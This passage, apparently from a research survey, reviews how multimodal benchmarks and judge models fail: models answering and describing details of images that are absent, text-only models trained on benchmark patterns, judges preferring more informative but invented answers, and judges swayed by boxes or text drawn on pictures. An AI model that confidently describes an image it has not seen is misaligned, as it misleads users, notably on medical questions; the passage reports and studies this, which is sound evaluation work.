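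On CV-Bench, a test of visual skills such as judging depth, this training raised the text-only model's score by 13.1 points. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mentioned them. On MMMU, the benchmark that MMMU-Pro is based on, training barely raised the score, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. GPT-4o was probably using background knowledge or had seen some of the questions before, which this method can't detect.

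A single run without images can miss such patterns. Without images, the untrained model scored about 25% on both MMStar, a set of questions chosen to require the image, and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in videos. Training then raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

Asadi and colleagues took this kind of training much further with ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They took a very small text-only model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set, without the X-rays. On the private test set, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

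The comparison shows that a model with no ability to see can get a top score on this test, even though the test questions are private. The private questions evidently follow patterns that a model can learn from the public ones. The comparison doesn't show that the frontier models ignored the X-rays. It is also little evidence of who is better at reading X-rays, because the radiologists had presumably not practiced on 100,000 ReXVQA questions.

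### Describing images that are not there

Asadi and colleagues also studied how models respond when an image is missing. Their benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds and license plates, but no images. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

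Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate reading BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Adding a common benchmark instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

If an image upload fails without the user noticing, a model may answer as though it had seen the image. This matters especially when the question is medical. Asadi and colleagues found that models did this less often in the ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces used for the tests. When the prompt mentioned an attachment, the models did it about as often in both.

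However, a model that invents an image when it has none may still attend closely to an image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which compares models' answers with and without images, notes that an answer alone can't show whether the model relied on the image. Training can also reduce the behavior. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), it cut the rate of such answers to blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models, though the trained models also declined to answer some questions about valid images.

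### Guessing and assuming an image is there

Benchmark builders have long tried to remove questions that can be answered without the image. One common filter is to tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and drop the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with "mirage mode", in which the model gets the same question with no hint that the image is missing.

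GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it did better in mirage mode in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five. A filter based on guessing would therefore keep many questions that the model can answer without the image.

The researchers suggest that a model that assumes there is an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. This is plausible but unproven, and they tested only one model. The guess-mode prompt also told GPT-5.1 to write down a reason for its choice, which could have affected its answers. Their mirage-mode prompts named the benchmark, and naming the benchmark raised accuracy in a separate test with Gemini 3 Pro, possibly because the model had learned the benchmark's patterns, or some of its questions, from the internet.

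Filters also become outdated as models improve. According to Brown and colleagues, the first step in building MMMU-Pro was to remove questions that text-only models answered correctly. GPT-5.1 still got 48% of MMMU-Pro right without images, almost twice the chance level.

### What happens when the compromised questions go

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter called B-Clean:

1. Run all the models under comparison in mirage mode.
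2. Remove every question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Compare the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

An optional step, which the researchers did not use here, trains a text-only model on the benchmark and also removes the questions that model gets right. Even without this step, B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark. The table shows each model's accuracy with images before and after the removal.

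| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

These drops overstate the problem because B-Clean also removes lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a benchmark's questions even if every one of them needed the image.

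The filter also keeps questions whose wording misleads the models. A model that gave the same answers with and without images would score zero on the cleaned version, however many questions it had answered correctly on the original. This probably explains how GPT-5.1 scored below chance on MicroVQA, at 15.4%.

The rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, but only between second and third place. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5.1 by about five questions, and on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 leads by about ten. Either lead could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.1 also lost its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro, which is harder to dismiss, though comparing this result with the effect of removing questions at random would make it more convincing. Brown and colleagues made such a comparison on VSI-Bench. Removing the most predictable questions widened the gap between one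 model's scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing as many at random left it unchanged.

In a larger study, *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found that filtering hardly affects rankings. They ran five models eight times each, without images, on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. They removed a question if the average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions, so a single lucky guess couldn't eliminate it. This removed 40.7% of the questions, and dropping those that were too easy or faulty left 7,262.

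After questions that don't need the image were removed, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.98. The top three models kept their places, and 21 of the 27 moved by one place at most. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the most, falling four places, followed by GPT-5, which fell from fifth to eighth. The correlation is high partly because the models differ widely and the remaining questions count in both rankings. Still, questions that don't need the image seem to inflate scores much more than they change the order of models.

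### Hallucination tests without the images

Asadi and colleagues tested general and medical benchmarks, and their results may not carry over to hallucination tests, because medical knowledge does not help a model answer "Is there a chair in the image?" Few researchers have published results for hallucination benchmarks with the images removed, but *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports them for seven open-weight models on POPE and AMBER.

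Without the images, accuracy on POPE fell from between 94% and 98% to about 50% for six models and 57% for the seventh, Gemma 3 12B. When the test also allowed "unknown" as an answer, four models answered "no" every time, which is arguably correct when there is no image and gets exactly half of POPE's questions right. The mirage scores would be a little over 50%, almost all of it due to chance. POPE scores therefore depend on the image, at least for models like these.

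A model trained on POPE questions might score better without images. The absent objects in POPE's popular set are all common, so the answer to a question about a rare object, such as a toaster, is almost always yes. A text-only model could learn this from examples, so developers who train on questions in POPE's format should check whether their models have learned it.

AMBER's image descriptions show a different problem. The table gives three of the models' results with and without the images.

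| Model | Images | Invented objects, share of those mentioned | Descriptions with an invented object | Labeled objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 6.8% | 32.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 76.6% | 95.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Yes | 8.1% | 26.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | No | 71.1% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | Yes | 5.1% | 31.7% | 52.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

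Without the images, Qwen3-VL-8B invented most of what it described, as one would expect. InternVL3-8B got perfect hallucination scores, presumably because it named no objects, and the share of Qwen3-VL-32B's descriptions that contained an invented object fell. Declining to describe a missing image is the right response, but these results show that AMBER's hallucination scores mean little unless they are read alongside the share of labeled objects the model mentioned.

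A question can also require an image without requiring the model to see the object it asks about. Lan and colleagues blacked out the object's exact outline in POPE images, and the models still answered that it was there in 67% to 94% of cases. That is partly reasonable, since a black shape like a dog suggests a dog. But when they replaced the object with an unrelated one in 117 images, the six models they tested still answered yes to the original object in 27% to 63% of cases. A model can apparently answer many of POPE's questions from the rest of the scene, and relying on the scene this way causes hallucinations when the expected object is absent.

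HallusionBench partly guards against models answering without using the image. Guan and colleagues edited many of the images so that the correct answer to the same question changes, for example by swapping Delaware and Arizona on a map. A model that relies on memory gives the same answer to both versions and gets at least one wrong. When they scored the versions of each question together, random answers got 15.6%, and only two of the 15 models, GPT-4V and Claude 3, did better. They did not test the questions about images with the images removed. Yuan and colleagues included HallusionBench in their text-only tests but did not report a separate result for it.

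### What would settle the question

The simplest remedy is for every benchmark to report each model's ordinary score, its score without images, and the chance level. Some new benchmarks already test models without images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, the model passed only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three attempts. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, includes one test without the images and another without the questions.

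Tests without images often leave out the models that most people use. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) removed the images for six open models, and their accuracy on the benchmark's reference questions fell by 34 to 61 points. The paper did not run this test on the proprietary models, partly because of the cost.

Private test sets would help with memorized questions, but the ReXVQA result shows that the private questions also need to differ in pattern from any public training set. Before releasing a benchmark, its builders could train a text-only model on the public questions and test it on the private ones.

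Even a large drop in accuracy without images doesn't show whether a model used the image on questions it can answer either way. Suppose two models both score 90% with images, but one scores 60% without them and the other 30%. The model with the smaller drop may rely less on the image, or it may have learned more relevant facts in training. Edited images like those in HallusionBench can help distinguish these explanations, because a model that uses the image will change its answer when the relevant detail changes.

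## Whether judge models check answers against the image

A judge model can also reach its verdict from the text alone. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, give an example in which someone asks for the name of the park in a photograph. One answer says that the image doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and says it is inscribed on the bench, but the bench has no such inscription. People preferred the first answer, but the judge chose the second. When the researchers asked the judge the question directly, it correctly replied that the image doesn't show the name, so it could get the necessary information from the image but didn't use it when comparing the answers.

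### What judges lose without the image

Zou and colleagues tested judges on two sets of preference pairs. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs on tasks such as captioning, reading text and mathematics. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 harder pairs, many of them about hallucination. Each judge compared the same answers with and without the image, and the researchers subtracted one result from the other:

image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it.

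| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | Score | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 1.0 | 61.1% | 57.9% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 2.0 | 56.3% | 53.7% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 59.5% | 55.4% | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | −1.0 | 48.8% | 46.3% | 2.5 |

GPT-4o gave about 40 more correct verdicts out of 1,247 on VL-RewardBench when it could see the image than when it could not. LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

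A judge with a score near zero gets no useful information from the image on the pairs tested, but it doesn't necessarily ignore the image. If the image changed a fifth of its verdicts, half for the better and half for the worse, the score would be exactly zero. The score may also be near zero because the pairs are easy to judge from the text, for instance when one answer is incoherent.

### Favoring the more informative answer

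Zou and colleagues suspected that judges were choosing the more informative answer, meaning the one that adds more explanations, facts or examples to a minimal reply. To test this, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image or considering whether the answers were correct. It agreed with people on 91% of a sample from one benchmark and 94% of a sample from the other.

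They then divided the pairs into those where people preferred the more informative answer and those where people preferred the less informative one, usually because the more informative one was wrong. A judge's informativeness bias is its accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. The table gives the results for MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Judge | More informative answer is better | More informative answer is worse | Informativeness bias |
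|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

GPT-4o chose the more informative answer in 85% of the pairs where people preferred it and in 74% of the pairs where they didn't. The first four judges were 41 to 59 percentage points less accurate when people preferred the less informative answer.

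Phi-4-multimodal has the smallest informativeness bias, but it isn't the best at checking answers. It chose the more informative answer in 69% of the first group and 61% of the second, so its verdicts hardly depended on which answer people thought was better. A small bias doesn't show that a judge checks answers well, because a judge that chose at random would have no bias.

The overall accuracy hides all this because misleading pairs are in the minority. If m is their share of the benchmark, then

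overall accuracy = (1 − m) × accuracy on the first group + m × accuracy on the second.

In MLLM-as-a-Judge, the more informative answer is the right choice in 68% of pairs. GPT-4o chooses correctly in 85.3% of those pairs and 26.3% of the others, or about 66% overall. A program that always picked the more informative answer would score 68%, slightly more than GPT-4o scores with the image. When Zou and colleagues removed pairs until the two groups were equal in size, the judges' accuracy fell from over 65% to around 55%, compared with the 50% that the program would get.

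An even split isn't necessarily more realistic, since the more informative answer may well be the better one most of the time in ordinary use. But when a judge compares a cautious model with one that invents details, many of the pairs will be misleading, and those comparisons matter most for hallucination.

Wrong labels can make the bias look larger than it is. People usually prefer the more informative answer, so labeling errors make up a larger share of the smaller group, where people prefer the less informative one. If 10% of the labels in a benchmark with this mix were wrong, a perfect judge would score about 96% on the larger group and 77% on the smaller, an apparent bias of 19 points. Zou and colleagues corrected the labeling errors they found before testing the judges. Any they missed could not explain GPT-4o's 26% on the smaller group, because a perfect judge would score below 50%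 there only if most of that group's labels were wrong.

The image helped more on the misleading pairs, which is consistent with judges using it to some extent. Without the image, the judges' informativeness bias grew by up to 18.6 points.

### Why controlling for length is not enough

A preference for longer answers does not seem to explain all of this bias, even though informative answers tend to be longer. Zou and colleagues measured length bias the same way, as accuracy when people preferred the longer answer minus accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. It was 33 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, much less than their informativeness biases of 59 and 41.

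They also made the answers nearly equal in length. GPT-4o expanded the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or padding its content without adding information, and the researchers kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by no more than five words. Informativeness bias fell from 59 to 45 points for GPT-4o, from 53 to 40 for Llama, and from 41 to 34 for Gemini. Part of the bias is therefore tied to length, but most of it remains when the lengths are similar.

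This makes sense, because inventing a park name takes no more words than admitting that the name isn't visible. The padding may account for some of the remaining effect, since a judge could reasonably give a repetitive answer a lower score. A cleaner test would have people write pairs of equally long answers in which only one makes a specific claim.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

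Since the judges could often answer the questions themselves, Zou and colleagues first had each judge write its own answer to use as a reference. This helped the judges catch some invented details, but it also led them to reject true details missing from their references. In one case, a judge marked down a correct description of where a sign was because its reference didn't include the position.

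Their solution, BIRCH (Balanced Informativeness and Correctness with a Truthful Anchor), builds the reference from the answers under comparison:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects what is wrong and removes what the image doesn't support. If an answer mentions a Boeing 747 but the picture doesn't show the model clearly, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model can't be confirmed.
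2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, the anchor, which contains the true details from both.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

An invented detail now conflicts with the anchor, while a true detail appears in it. The table shows how the anchor changed GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Method | All pairs | More informative answer is better | More informative answer is worse |
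|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

BIRCH improved all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. Judges with weaker vision gained less, presumably because they correct fewer mistakes in the first step. In a timing test with one open-weight judge, BIRCH increased the time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

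Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in more than half of the misleading pairs. Some of these errors came from a wrong anchor. In one pair, the answers gave the same figure as 5,200 million and 5.2 million, and the judge copied the incorrect 5.2 million into the anchor. In another, the anchor was right, but the judge still preferred the more informative answer.

*MJ1* (2026) proposes a related procedure. The judge describes the images, splits both answers into separate claims, and checks each claim against its description before scoring them. The procedure's success depends on whether the description covers the disputed detail. Zou and colleagues found that adding an ordinary caption hardly helped their judges. In the park example, the caption didn't mention whether the name was visible, so the judge still accepted the invented name.

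### What happens when the image is blank or wrong

In the tests described so far, judges compare two answers, but benchmarks such as MMHal-Bench score one answer at a time. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tests 26 models as judges of single answers, with some of the models run both with and without extended reasoning. Its 1,804 samples come from 29 existing benchmarks, with new questions written to require the image. Each judge scores an answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after one of nine changes to the input.

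Five of the changes should lower the score:

- a black image in place of the original
- an empty question
- both a black image and an empty question
- an unrelated question
- an unrelated image

The other four should not change it. They add a detailed caption to the question, attach an irrelevant image to a text-only task, alter the image's appearance without changing its content, or write words from the question on the image.

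For the first five, Lee and colleagues calculate how much of the possible drop actually occurs. If y is the original score and ŷ the new one, then

deviation = (y − ŷ) ÷ (y − 1),

with any rise in the score counted as zero. An answer that falls from 9 to 7 has lost two of the eight points it could lose, so its deviation is 0.25. A fall from 9 to 1 gives 1. The benchmark averages this over all answers that originally scored above 1.

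For the other four, a good judge should have a high conformity:

conformity = 1 − |y − ŷ| ÷ (the largest change possible from y).

The same drop from 9 to 7 gives 0.75. Together, the two measures distinguish a judge that responds to the right changes from one whose scores vary for no reason.

The table shows the deviation of eight judges. All but GPT-4.1 mini and LLaVA-Critic-72B used extended reasoning.

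| Judge | Black image | Empty question | Both | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

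With a black image, Gemini 3 Pro's deviation of 0.91 is equivalent to a score falling from 9 to about 1.7, and GPT-5.1's 0.19 to a fall from 9 to about 7.5. GPT-5.1 was hardly stricter when it had neither an image nor a question to check the answer against. Gemini 3 Pro's conformity was between 0.89 and 0.95, about the same as GPT-5.1's, so its larger deviation wasn't simply a result of more erratic scoring.

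Even the lowest deviations probably overstate how much the judges used the image. The formula counts falls in score but ignores rises, so random variation alone produces a positive number. A judge that scored every answer 9 or 7 at random, without using the image, would have a deviation of about 0.06, slightly more than GPT-4.1 mini had with a black image.

Neither size nor special training guarantees a good judge. LLaVA-Critic was trained to evaluate other models' answers, but its 72-billion-parameter version reacted less to a black image than its 7-billion one did (0.15 versus 0.24). Extended reasoning usually helped, raising Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.54 to 0.68 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.11 to 0.39. But Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning version scored lower than its ordinary version (0.18 versus 0.34).

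Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges and let them decline to give a score, since one could object that no score is right when the image is missing. GPT-5 mini declined 17% of the time, Qwen3-VL-8B 26% and LLaVA-Critic-7B 7%. The overall results changed little when the researchers left those cases out. Leaving them out is arguably too harsh on the judges, because declining to judge an answer about a black image shows that the judge noticed the problem. But the judges still scored most cases, and those scores were no better grounded than before.

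Telling the judge to inspect the question, image and answer in turn also helped only modestly. The average score across all nine tests rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and barely changed for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

A judge that does look at the image can still base its score on the wrong things in it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested eight judges that score how well a generated picture matches the instruction used to create it. The researchers altered 500 such pictures without improving the match. Drawing boxes around the main objects raised GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05, and writing the instruction across the picture raised it to 1.64. GPT-4.1's average rose less, from 1.78 to 2.01 with the boxes and 1.89 with the written instruction. Warning a judge to ignore superficial changes barely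 helped. For GPT-4.1 mini, a black border raised scores by 10.4% without the warning and 10.1% with it.

These judges were grading pictures, whereas hallucination benchmarks grade text about a picture that the tested model didn't make. The tested model therefore can't raise its score by drawing boxes on the picture. But if the picture contains a sign or a caption, the judge may give the printed words too much weight.

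### Can a judge fail such a test and still use the image?

Another way to test a judge is to edit the image so that a false statement becomes true. If an answer says that the tallest bar in a chart is blue when it is red, researchers can recolor the bar blue and see whether the verdict changes. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) argue in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that people misread the results of such tests. An edit can't change the verdict if the judge doesn't detect it, so when the new color is hard to make out, a judge that uses the image may give the same verdict as one that ignores it. Khanbayov and Kurban call this problem the perceptibility confound.

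They propose reporting two measures together. The first is the Verdict Grounding Score (VGS):

VGS is the share of a judge model's verdicts that change when an edit reverses the truth, minus the share that change when the image is re-encoded with the same content.

The second term removes changes unrelated to what the image shows. A judge that ignores the image has a VGS of zero.

The second measure, GEDR, is how often a judge detects errors in the text when the image is unedited. The judge scores a correct explanation and a copy with one false visual detail, and it detects the error if it scores the correct one higher. A judge that can't see the image should do this at most half the time, unless the wording reveals the error.

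On 100 questions about charts, LLaVA-OneVision changed its verdict after about 24% of the truth-reversing edits and 3% of the re-encodings, giving it a VGS of 0.21. It also detected 65% of the false details in the text. Khanbayov and Kurban assume that the verdict depends only on whether the judge's reading of one detail matches the explanation. If so, the judge read that detail correctly in 65% of the original charts and 24% of the edited ones. The 41-point gap is then the rate at which the judge failed to register the edits, and does not measure whether it looks at charts in general.

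Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets. GEDR was at least as high as VGS in 35 of the 36 combinations. In the two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about half of the edits whose original detail it could read. They leave open whether judges don't see the other edits, or see them but trust their expectations instead.

Six combinations had a VGS below 0.20 but a GEDR above 0.50. The researchers call these certified false alarms, because someone relying on VGS alone would wrongly conclude that the judge ignores the image. The clearest example is Llama 3.2 Vision judging answers about the capital of a state highlighted on a map of the United States. The judge detected every false detail (GEDR 1.00), but its verdict never changed when the researchers highlighted a different state (VGS 0.00).

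This example rests on 22 questions, all of the same kind. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large contrast, because even the least favorable plausible values would be about 0.85 and 0.15. The edit's visibility doesn't seem to explain it either. Khanbayov and Kurban found that Llama's average score moved by 1.7 points after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off between good and bad verdicts. Because the test reduced each score to pass or fail, it missed Llama's response to the edit.

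Rejecting Llama as a judge would not necessarily have been a mistake either. It detected 51% of the false details on charts and 41% on images from HallusionBench, about what guessing would achieve. When the researchers had eight judges pick the best of several explanations of a chart, Llama chose a visually wrong one 71% of the time, more often than any other judge.

Among the other false alarms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench is a convincing case. It detected 71% of the errors on 104 questions, with a VGS of 0.19. The remaining four have detection rates between 51% and 58%, which could be due to chance. Some of these may still be real false alarms, because judges often give both explanations the same score, which lowers the detection rate expected from guessing.

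The argument is sound as a warning about subtle edits, but it doesn't account for the judges' results in *MM-JudgeBias*, because a black image or an unrelated photograph is an obvious change. GPT-5.1 had a deviation of only 0.30 with unrelated photographs, and weak visual perception is unlikely to be the reason.

Khanbayov and Kurban raise a separate objection to tests that remove the image, which also applies to the image reliance score. A judge may react to a missing image even if its verdicts don't depend on what an image shows. In their tests, four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it was replaced with another image. Four open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern, with 24% and 41%. In Lee and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reacted more to an unrelated image (0.91) than to a black one (0.56). The two studies use different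 tasks and count different things, so it makes sense to test any judge with both a blank image and a replacement.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to distinguish judges that misread an image from judges that read it correctly but still misjudge answers about it. They made wrong answers by changing only a visual detail in correct ones, such as a color or a count, while keeping the reasoning plausible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of cases. The researchers then asked it the underlying question directly. It also got that question wrong in 14.0% of all cases, so it had probably misread the image. In the other 16.4%, it answered correctly but had misjudged the pair. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained specifically as a judge, made the first kind of error in 9.4% of cases and the second in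 14.1%.

A judge can answer the direct question correctly without being able to see the altered detail, so the split is approximate. But it suggests that the perceptibility confound and the failure Zou and colleagues describe both occur in these small models, about equally often. Training on answers altered in this way reduced Flex-Judge's errors to 6.7% and 7.6%, though the test used the same sort of alterations.

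These findings are compatible with high detection rates. In Khanbayov and Kurban's detection test, the two explanations differ in one detail, so the judge has little else to compare. In Zou and colleagues' pairs, one answer is also richer than the other. A judge may detect a false detail when the answers are otherwise identical, but miss it or give it little weight when the false answer seems more helpful.

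Newer judges seem to do better. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average VGS (0.70) and the highest GEDR (0.87) of the nine judges. GPT-4o, which many of the benchmarks described earlier use as their judge, scored 0.43 and 0.65.

### Withholding the image and supplying a reference

If judges use images poorly, a benchmark can withhold the image and have the judge compare each answer with a written reference, as MMHal-Bench and HQH do. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* also does this by default and requires its judge to treat the reference as correct.

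This removes several of the problems above. The judge can't misread a chart or be swayed by words printed on a picture, and it can use the reference to catch an invented park name without seeing the bench. Images can also distract judges. *MM-JudgeBias* found that adding an irrelevant image to a text-only task changed some scores. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested thirteen judges on text alone and with aligned or misleading images, and concludes that irrelevant images make judges less stable without informing them.

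*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models with and without access to the image. The study collected about 400 answers by five models to Japanese prompts that are dangerous only in combination with an image, such as "Should I jump in front of this?" with a photograph of a train. Two people rated each answer for safety, and a third settled disagreements. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o then judged the same answers when given the image, a human-written reference answer, both or neither. The table gives macro F1 and recall, which here is the share of unsafe answers that the judge identified.

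| The judge receives | Gemini 3 Flash, macro F1 | Gemini 3 Flash, recall | GPT-4o, macro F1 | GPT-4o, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 | 28% | 0.61 | 24% |
| Image only | 0.68 | 32% | 0.67 | 34% |
| Reference only | 0.70 | 51% | 0.66 | 60% |
| Both | 0.73 | 48% | 0.66 | 70% |

A judge with only the reference did about as well overall as one with only the image, and it caught far more of the unsafe answers. Adding the image to the reference helped Gemini slightly and left GPT-4o's macro F1 unchanged. Only about 40 of the answers were unsafe, so Gemini's recall figures of 51% and 48% differ by roughly one answer, while the reference raised recall by much more than that. The judges' agreement with people, in Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.20 to 0.30 without the reference and 0.45 to 0.55 with it. Agreement between two people was 0.68.

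The reference also caused new mistakes. When GPT-4o had the image, adding the reference lowered the accuracy of its "unsafe" verdicts from 45% to 30%. Unlike Gemini, it began to mark down safe but curt answers, such as a bare "No", because they differed from the fuller reference.

Noe and colleagues studied safety, where the verdict usually depends on one fact about the image. Once the reference mentions the train, the judge has nearly all the information it needs. Many questions in hallucination benchmarks are equally narrow. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), which tests whether misleading text changes what models report seeing, gives its judge the correct visual answer. One author reviewed 719 of the judge's verdicts and accepted 718.

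That figure probably overstates the judge's accuracy, because the reviewer could see the judge's verdict before deciding. The paper also tested a version of the judge that was given only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and was not told what kind of text had accompanied the image. The two versions agreed on 92.5% of answers given after true or irrelevant text but on only 85.7% of those given after false text, so at least one of them must make mistakes fairly often.

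Captions and other long descriptions are harder to judge against a reference alone. A judge can use the reference "a red bus" to reject "a blue bus", but not to check whether a man is waving from the window. Without the image, the judge has to ignore such extra claims or guess, unless the reference lists everything in the picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* instructs its judge to ignore extra detail that is correct. That is reasonable for testing whether models get the answer right, but a hallucination benchmark has to check which details are correct.

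For long answers, it is probably better to give the judge both the image and a list of facts, as FACTS Multimodal does, and to check separately whether the judge notices false details that the list doesn't cover. Researchers could repeat Noe and colleagues' four-way comparison on captions in which people have marked every unsupported claim. If the judge caught as many of those claims without the image as with it, the image would not be helping the judge find them.

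## How judge errors change scores and rankings

Two rates determine how a judge's errors change a hallucination score: the share of hallucinated answers that it catches, and the share of sound answers (those without hallucinations) that it clears. Suppose a judge catches 80% of hallucinated answers and clears 90% of sound ones. If a model hallucinates in 10 of 100 answers, the judge flags 8 of those 10 along with 9 of the 90 sound answers, and so reports a rate of 17%. A model with a true rate of 20% gets a score of 24%, made up of 16 correct flags and 8 false alarms. In general,

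measured rate = h × c + (1 − h) × (1 − s),

where h is the model's true hallucination rate, c is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge catches, and s is the share of sound answers that it clears.

The gap between the two models shrinks from ten points to seven, and a model that never hallucinated would still score 10%. False alarms therefore make up more of the score as models improve. For a model with a true rate of 2%, the measured rate would be 11.4%, and 86% of the judge's flags would be wrong. For models that hallucinate in more than a third of their answers, the measured rate is too low.

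### Correcting a score

Solving the equation for h gives a correction:

h = (measured rate + s − 1) ÷ (c + s − 1).

For the first model, this is (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.70, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

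The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates hallucinated answers from sound ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags both kinds equally often. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

The values of c and s have to come from human-checked answers, and a small sample can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a text-only study, looked at models that recommend items missing from a catalog. For one catalog, people had labeled only three missing items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. An uncorrected rate can also look accurate by luck. The study's judge made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly cancelled and moved the overall rate by only four points.

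For the model with a true rate of 10%, people's labels on 100 random answers would estimate the rate to within about 6 points. Using the same labels to estimate c and s and then correct the judge's score would give an estimate within about 9 points, however many answers the judge has scored, so the developer would do better to use the labels alone. The formula saves work only if the developer can estimate c and s once and reuse them for many models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that such reuse is valid if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct.

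A method called PPI++ makes better use of a small sample. It starts from people's labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

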